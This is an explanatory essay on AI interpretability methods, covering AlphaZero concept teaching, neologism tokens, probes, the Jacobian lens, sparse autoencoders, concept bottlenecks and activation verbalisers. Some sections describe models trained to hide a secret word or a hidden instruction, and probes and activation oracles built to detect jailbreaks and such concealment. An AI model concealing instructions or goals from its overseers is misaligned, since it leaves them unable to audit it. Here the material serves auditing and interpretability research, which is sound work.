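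It is harder to tell what the players learned. The grandmasters had no control group, whereas the AI students were compared with students trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have noticed that the right answer tended to be a quiet, odd-looking move and started looking for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious moves, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't rule it out. A comparison with a second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have shown which explanation was right. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

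The experiment also did not make the concepts intelligible, which would require someone to state what they encode. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues offer rough descriptions and warn that these oversimplify. The grandmasters seem to have acquired a skill, as a student learns a pattern from worked examples before they can explain it.

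### New words for machine concepts

The players had no words for what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to invent them. Their premise is that people and models divide the world into different concepts, even where they seem to agree. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity correlated with positive or negative sentiment in text, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the neuron tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new name, such as sentiment$_M$ (M for machine), would remind them that it probably doesn't.

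One objection is that people already have all the words they need, since a long enough description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist, but point out that a paragraph can't be combined with other words the way "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Others would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits to new vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map has not been enough to understand the worm. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations, but keeps enough to be informative.

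The argument establishes less than the paper's title claims. The authors concede that people can refer to a concept by name without understanding it. Calling the neuron sentiment$_M$ guards against hastily equating its concept with ordinary sentiment, but somebody still has to find out how the two differ, and would presumably describe the differences in ordinary words.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into a method. A language model stores an embedding for every token, a list of numbers that enters the first layer when the token appears. The researchers added one new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained only that token's embedding. To make the token mean "brief", they added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the token in the gap, to each of 700 questions. One-sentence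 responses from a stronger model served as examples to imitate, and Gemma's usual long responses served as examples to avoid.

They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

$$\frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word shortened Gemma's answers to about two sentences, closing 98% of that gap. The average across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, was 92%. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers.

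Gemma could also describe some of the new words, although its training had included no descriptions of them. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show a complete failure to understand the question. To check these descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Descriptions that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the figure was only 32%. The researchers suspect that in this case Gemini based its description on the many "likes" in Gemma's replies rather than on Gemma's account of the word.

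Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because no English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief". A description can therefore pass their test and still mislead a human reader, since the test measures the description's effect on models.

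Most of this work did the reverse of the chess study. People chose the concepts, such as flattery and brevity, and taught them to a model. One exception is closer to a machine concept, and English has no word for it. It covers answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new token, 67% of responses had this property, compared with 28% when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. But they didn't test whether a person could learn to recognise such answers, which a new word for a machine concept would have to make possible.

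### Do better models make better teachers?

If models that are better at solving problems are also better at explaining their solutions, learning from models might become easier as they improve. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this with 118 participants in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*. Each participant discussed strategies for a problem with a language model, then carried out a solution alone, so they could not succeed by copying from the model. Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better results, but the strength of the relationship varied and some models were clear exceptions. The researchers conclude that conveying knowledge is a separate ability that developers would have to train for.

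One plausible reason is that models are poor at judging what people find difficult. Researchers asked more than 20 language models, including GPT-5, to estimate how hard exam questions would be for students, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. Models that could answer the questions mostly failed to identify why students struggled with them.

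In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied how to teach a concept that was already an ordinary human idea. The task was to find a broken component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven yields only 0.54. A learning program learned this strategy and expressed it as logical rules. The researchers' automated pipeline, LENS, then used several language models to interpret the rules, summarise them in plain English and score the summaries.

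They define the benefit of an explanation as the average score of people who studied it minus the average score of people who learned from examples alone:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

After training on circuits, participants faced 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The same halving strategy works well on all three kinds. The automated explanations gave no advantage over learning without explanations. Short explanations by experts helped only participants who had performed well at the start. Yet the language models acting as judges had rated the automated explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies. Some of the highly rated explanations for one task were incorrect because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them.

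The rules were explicit and the idea of halving is simple, so the failure can't be due to a concept that people lack or activations they can't read. Earlier experiments found that explanations do harm when following them takes more effort than solving the problem unaided, and Ai and colleagues suspect something similar here. The results are exploratory, but they suggest that a readable and correct account of what a system has learned may still teach people nothing. Other trials have tested a separate question, whether explanations help people judge a model's answers.

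### Will models and people converge?

There would be less to learn from capable models if they represented the world much as people do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for a related claim, that different models are converging on a shared way of representing the world. The paper compared which inputs different models treat as similar. For instance, if a vision model places two photographs close together, a language model may also place their captions close together. More capable models agreed with each other more. The paper suggests that this is because all models learn from traces of the same world, and fewer ways of representing it work as a model has to handle more tasks. Agreement between vision and language models was still far below the measure's maximum, and the paper left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

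AlphaZero provides some evidence that models can also converge on the same concepts as people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the model's representations and human chess concepts, although the model had never seen a human game. The structure of chess was apparently enough to lead both AlphaZero and people to some of the same ideas.

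Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and people's to widen again. They argue that models moved closer to people while catching up with human abilities, but that a model that surpasses people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do. They add that models still react to changes people find meaningless, such as a single irrelevant word in a prompt. The first argument has a weakness, because a machine can surpass people by calculating faster with the same concepts, as early chess computers did. The second argument is stronger, and the non-robust image features are an example of it.

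Even if models agreed with one another, they might not agree with people. Gemma and Gemini both responded to "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning the word does not have for English speakers. Both models come from Google and may have learned this meaning from related training data, so the example is weak evidence about models in general. But it shows why researchers would need to compare models with people directly.

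An average over ordinary inputs can also hide the most important differences. AlphaZero's games spanned only about 5% more directions in layer 19 than human games did, but a player could share nearly all of AlphaZero's ideas and still miss the winning move. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and human players differ partly in when they apply an idea. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to keeping valuable pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If they are right, grandmasters partly lack experience in using familiar ideas in unfamiliar positions, which they could gain from examples without any new words.

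## How far do simple tools and networks built to be readable get?

People often want to know whether a model has detected something they can already name, such as harmful intent in a user's request. Finding out requires no new vocabulary and may not require an elaborate tool.

### Probes

To build a probe for harmful intent, a researcher collects a few thousand requests, labels each one as harmful or harmless, runs them through the target model and saves the activation $h$ from one layer. A linear probe consists of a list of weights $w$, one for each entry of the activation, and a constant $b$. It estimates the probability that a request is harmful as

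$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training on labelled activations adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, while the target model's weights stay fixed. The trained classifier then gives a probability for each new request. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a larger one could itself compute the property from other information in the activation, in which case its success would reveal little about the model.

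In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes trained to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the test requests contained new jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The probes were nearly perfect even on this test set.

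A person still has to find out what a probe responds to. The DeepMind team took its harmful and harmless requests from different collections and found that the two sets also differed in formatting, such as brackets at the end. A probe could have separated them by the brackets alone, so the team removed those differences. Even a probe that responds to the right property doesn't show that the model uses that property, as with the patients' ages in the X-ray networks. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

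In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) intervened in this way for hundreds of concepts. They extracted a direction for each concept from a model's activations, then used it to push the model's answers towards the concept. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The representations also helped detect toxic content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Classifiers built on these representations were more accurate than models that judged the answers directly. *Science* published the work in February 2026, and the researchers conclude that models contain more knowledge than their responses show, according to UC San Diego.

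Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may not rely on that direction in normal use. A strong push could act through parts of the network that contribute little on ordinary text. The method also finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for.

### Reading activations as words

The logit lens needs no list of concepts because it uses the language model's own vocabulary. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token. This gives every token a score, with the highest scores going to the most likely next tokens. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from a middle layer, which produces a ranked list of tokens without any labels or training.

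Suppose activations have two entries, and the rows for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A final activation of (2, 1) gives "spider" a score of 2 and "ant" a score of 1. If an earlier layer stores the same information in the opposite order, its activation is (1, 2), and the logit lens wrongly ranks "ant" first. The logit lens therefore works best in late layers, where the format is close to the final one. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that brings its reading closer to the model's final output. But this training favors corrections that skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer.

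In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which bases its correction on cause and effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to each entry of a middle-layer activation would change each entry of the final one. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. In the example with two entries, raising the first entry raises only the second entry of the final activation, and the reverse, so multiplying (1, 2) by the Jacobian gives (2, 1). The unembedding matrix then correctly puts "spider" first. For a layer $\ell$, the full procedure is

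$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $t$ is the position of a token in the text and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. "Norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers all these pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the words that an activation generally makes more likely with the particular use that this prompt makes of it. Averaging keeps the general tendency, so the J-lens lists words that the model is disposed to produce now or later.

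The best-known test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without producing the word "spider", but the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two strengths at every token, and left the rest of the activation alone. If $V$ contains the two directions and $c$ the two strengths, the new activation is

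$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

For example, if the strengths were 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap would make them 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The "spider" direction might already contain some trace of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. They also tried 50 such questions, replacing each concept with a random one from the same category. The swap produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

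In a broader test, the researchers applied the same swap to different questions about a country, month, animal or number. The swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked especially badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or the J-lens directions for number words don't match the ones the model uses.

The J-lens experiments also show that information can be present in a model without affecting a particular task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and exchanged the "Spanish" and "French" directions while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens output about as often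 in every task, so someone who only looked for the word could not have told which tasks the exchange would affect.

In another experiment, the researchers built a probe direction for the unspoken intermediate concept in each of 90 questions, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part fixed. Most of what a probe detects may therefore contribute little to the model's answer.

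A person using the J-lens still has to interpret a list of words. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which are easy to understand in that setting. But a short list can be consistent with several explanations of what a model is doing. The basic version covers only concepts whose name is a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. A small set of J-lens directions never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance. The main results come from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

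### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that have no one-word name. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions at those strengths to rebuild the activation as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

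The function $f$ sets many strengths to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, which penalizes using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

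In the superposition example, a scan with a drain and a pacemaker had the activation (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild it from one unit of drain and one of pacemaker. It could also use two units of each and one of rib fracture, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is the correct one.

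The same penalty can also favour a misleading entry. An entry for "drain with pacemaker" in the direction (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild the activation at a strength of 1, for half the penalty. Whether training produces such an entry depends partly on how often the two devices appear separately and how many entries the dictionary can hold.

Training gives each entry a direction but no description, so researchers usually have a language model write one and then test it by prediction, much as OpenAI did for neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe each entry from up to 15 passages. A second copy of the model used the description to judge which of 100 new passages activated the entry, and the description's score was the share of passages judged correctly. Half of the passages activated the entry, so guessing would score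 about 0.5.

The dictionary turns an activation into a list of active entries, each with a strength and a label. The list is much shorter than the dictionary but still long. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 could be active per token, depending on the setting. A person must decide which labels to believe and combine them into an account of what the model is doing.

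### Do the entries reflect what the model learned?

An autoencoder may have accurate reconstructions and high-scoring labels without having found features that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for the randomized models scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

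One explanation Heap and colleagues offer is that text already has the sparse structure that the autoencoder is designed to find, since any sentence mentions very few of the things it could. A random network may preserve much of that structure. The autoencoder would then be describing the text, and its labels could be accurate without revealing anything the model had learned.

The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The revised title makes a narrower, better-supported claim about the scores. Entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth in the random networks, but became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models. The autoencoders had therefore captured a difference that training makes, but the label scores did not reflect it.

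Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they kept each dictionary direction close to its random starting point throughout training. This version's labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Its scores were also similar on identifying topics (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

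This version was only partly random, because the autoencoder could still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers froze the dictionary completely, an autoencoder of one common design explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training. The score for changing facts also fell, to between 0.57 and 0.62. However, a frozen dictionary could match a trained one on identifying topics, because a few of its tens of thousands of random directions will fit almost any topic by chance.

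Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew the correct features. They packed 3,200 features into activations with 100 entries and made about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The best design had recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so having more features than entries doesn't alone explain the failure. This failure matters because an investigator may be looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model misleads its user.

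### Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks?

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so some researchers judge autoencoders by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. For each task they selected the dictionary entries whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those entries instead of on the original activation.

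They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. The autoencoder probes were picked on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. The probes also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that their early results often favoured autoencoders until they found a strong simple method for comparison.

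In the DeepMind study of harmful requests, a probe on a single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on new kinds of requests than an ordinary linear probe. A linear probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did distinctly worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep them as a tool.

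Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these tasks all start from a concept someone has already chosen. They find it unsurprising that a probe on the original activation wins, because a rebuilt activation cannot contain more information than the original. But a probe cannot suggest a concept nobody has thought of. They point to research that used autoencoders to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. These properties can be familiar, such as surprise, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which of them matter.

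The DeepMind study partly supports the reply, because the team found the telltale brackets with a sparse autoencoder. But Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the brackets without it, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues matched the autoencoders' success at finding faulty data with simpler methods. To judge autoencoders as a discovery tool, we therefore need comparisons with other discovery tools, and there are fewer of those.

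Another objection is that the dictionary depends on arbitrary choices. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn different entries, and a broad entry in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones in a larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of the dictionary is still stable. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match at all five larger sizes. Some broad entries disappeared in larger dictionaries but returned in even larger ones.

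Stable entries make the dictionary look less arbitrary, but they don't resolve the objection from random networks. A feature could recur in every dictionary because it is common in the text, whether or not the model learned to use it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method.

### Making the network readable from the start

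In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop training unreadable models and explaining them afterwards. She observed that an explanation which imitates a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it always gave the same output as the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is among the other 10%.

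Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence. Rudin showed that a short list of rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin argued that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable.

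This argument works best for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age and number of offences. A rule about the brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray would be as hard to understand as a weight. For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a person can see which example a decision depended on.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those concepts alone. Suppose an X-ray network scores a blurred lung edge at 0.9 and a chest drain at 0.8, and its second stage calculates the score for fluid as twice the first minus the second, which gives 1.0. A doctor who can see that the edge is sharp can change the 0.9 to 0, and the score for fluid drops to −0.8. The formula is a faithful explanation of the second stage because it is exactly what that stage computes.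 The first stage, from pixels to concepts, is still an ordinary network that nobody can read.

The concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe. Training rewards accurate diagnoses, so the network might learn to give a blurred edge 0.91 at one hospital and 0.90 at another, and the second stage could use that difference. Researchers call this leakage. De Santis, Tong and colleagues write in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that concept bottlenecks often do significantly worse than black boxes once researchers control for leakage. One reason is that people choose the concepts beforehand, and those concepts may predict the answer poorly or be impossible to learn from the data. Kulkarni writes in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that sparse autoencoders can find new features but don't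 guarantee that any particular concept will be among them.

De Santis and colleagues combined the two methods. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained image network, and a language model that can process images described each concept in words. They then built a bottleneck network that has to make each prediction from at most five of these concepts. On bird species and skin lesions, it was more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks but less accurate than black-box networks, according to daily.dev's *Improving AI models ability to explain their predictions*.

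MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes the method as converting any pretrained vision model into one that can explain its reasoning. The conversion produces a new network with different accuracy, and an explanation of its output may not hold for the original. A language model names the concepts and can get them wrong. For example, if an entry responded to the ruler that doctors sometimes photograph next to a suspicious mole, and the language model named that entry "irregular border", the explanation would be wrong but look medically sound.

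## How can one language model translate another's internal states into words?

The language models that label a sparse autoencoder's entries receive only text, whereas a verbaliser receives the activation itself. A researcher can copy an activation out of the target model and insert it into a prompt in place of a token's embedding, because the embedding that enters a model's first layer for each token usually has the same number of dimensions as the residual-stream activations in later layers. Getting an accurate description back is harder, because ordinary training never exposes a model to such an input.

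### Inserting an activation into a prompt

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used chat models' existing ability to repeat or summarise a passage. They wrote a prompt consisting of a placeholder and the request "Please repeat the previous message". While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the placeholder's activation in an early layer with the activation they wanted to read. The model then generated a sentence as if the activation were the message, without extra training.

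One test used short texts about a simulated world in which objects change state, as when someone opens a chest. The model received the activation from the last mention of an object and had to choose between two possible states. It chose correctly in 60 to 80% of cases, compared with about half for guessing, and did better with activations from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well as the model.

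A language model that has started a sentence tends to continue it, whether or not the activation supports the rest. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have encoded only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much more likely the activation makes it:

$$\text{relevance}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i},\, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i})$$

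Here $h$ is the inserted activation and $t_{<i}$ is the words before $t_i$. "Everest" might have a probability of 0.9 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.89. After "a popular tourist", "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is close to zero.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this idea. The researcher chooses the prompt, the layer and even the model that receives the activation. One prompt in the paper is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation inserted at the question mark. The pattern leads the model to name whatever the activation stands for. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight into the last layer.

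They used another prompt to follow how the model Vicuna 13B processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The prompt listed several names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder, where they inserted the activation of the last word, "Wales", from successive layers. Vicuna described a country in the United Kingdom for the first two layers, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6. Over these layers, the activation of "Wales" had gradually come to include information from the words before it.

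They also compared this method with linear probes on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's currency or a company's chief executive. It was clearly better on six and clearly worse on one. For chief executives, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the comparison favoured the new method, because its answer counted as correct if the right name appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of receiving layer, while only one prediction from the probe was scored. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe.

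It is also unclear how much of the answer the activation contained. To get the name of the largest city in the United States, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the activation for "States" into the prompt "The largest city in x". If the activation encoded only the country, later layers could still have supplied "New York City" from what the model learned in training. The researchers acknowledge that later layers can add information, so their method's output may include more than the activation encodes.

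Models that have not been trained to interpret activations also do so unreliably. Barez and colleagues explain that a foreign activation can push a model into internal states unlike any from its training, which may distort the result. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When a prompt asked for the topic of a document, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that only introduced a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs still degenerated into repeated text.

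### Training on questions with known answers

Training could fix this if researchers had activations paired with correct descriptions. Nobody can write those descriptions by looking at activations, but a researcher can create an activation whose content is at least partly known. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did so in *LatentQA* by giving the target model an instruction. In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the instruction is to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The activations should then encode that instruction. A commercial language model writes a question about how the assistant will respond and an answer saying that the assistant will show self-assured victory.

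As Pan and colleagues describe it, they then train a copy of the target model, the decoder, on these examples. It receives an activation $h$ and a question $q$, and training makes the known answer $a$ more probable:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(h,q,a)}\big[-\log P_\theta(a \mid q, h)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights. In some examples, the activations come only from the conversation after the instruction. The decoder must then use whatever trace the instruction left there, because the words of the instruction are not part of that text.

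The main weakness of this approach is its training data. Researchers can only write examples about information they know how to put into an activation, such as a tone of voice or a role to play. The decoder may handle those well but still fail on a hidden goal or a mistaken assumption. Barez and colleagues warn that the decoder may also memorise superficial links between activations and answers if the examples are too few or too similar.

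### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether more varied training would produce a decoder for general use. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers any question about an activation. They trained theirs on about one million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues' dataset
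- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the original text

Any text can supply examples for the prediction task, so this part of the training needs no labels. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that produced the activations.

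The oracle's prompt states which layer the activations come from, then contains one placeholder per activation and the question. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the activations grow too large during training, so they add the new activation to the old one after adjusting its length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

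Here $h_i$ is the placeholder's activation in an early layer, $v_i$ is the activation to be read, and the double bars stand for length. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $v_i$ is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) and adds it to $h_i$, which gives (3, 9). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, so this rescaling ensures that the oracle always receives them at the same strength relative to $h_i$.

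An oracle could succeed just by recovering the text that produced the activations and answering from that. To rule this out, the researchers trained information into a model's weights that was not in the text. They invented 100 people, gave each one a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes, and trained copies of several models on hundreds of made-up biographies and interviews per person. A copy then read only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name Maria's favourite food from the activations. The oracles had previously received activations only from the original models.

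The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, the figure was 35%. The scores may be low because the attributes were hard to find in the activations. The copies answered over 80% of open questions about the attributes correctly, but scored near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones.

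In another test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a third test, models followed a hidden instruction that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Across these two tests and one about the user's gender, the oracle did at least as well on two of the three secrets as methods that use only the model's text, such as prompting the model to continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

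Oracles can also compare two models. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's activations from those of a copy trained to give risky financial advice, then asked the oracle to describe the difference. Its answers helped an auditing program identify the subject of the extra training about as well as an earlier tool did, though that tool had to be tuned for each task. The researchers caution that oracles often guess wrong and answer even with little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

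### A description that must rebuild the activation

An oracle's user has to know what to ask, and its developers need examples with known answers. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a method with neither requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text conveyed a lot about the activation.

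The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose own weights stay fixed. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe the activation, which is inserted at a placeholder. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt and produces an activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation results from processing a description, whereas the original results from processing the text itself. A learned linear adjustment converts the first kind into the second.

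Training minimises the average squared error between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is a description it generates and $R$ is the reconstructor. To make the error easier to judge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

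$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

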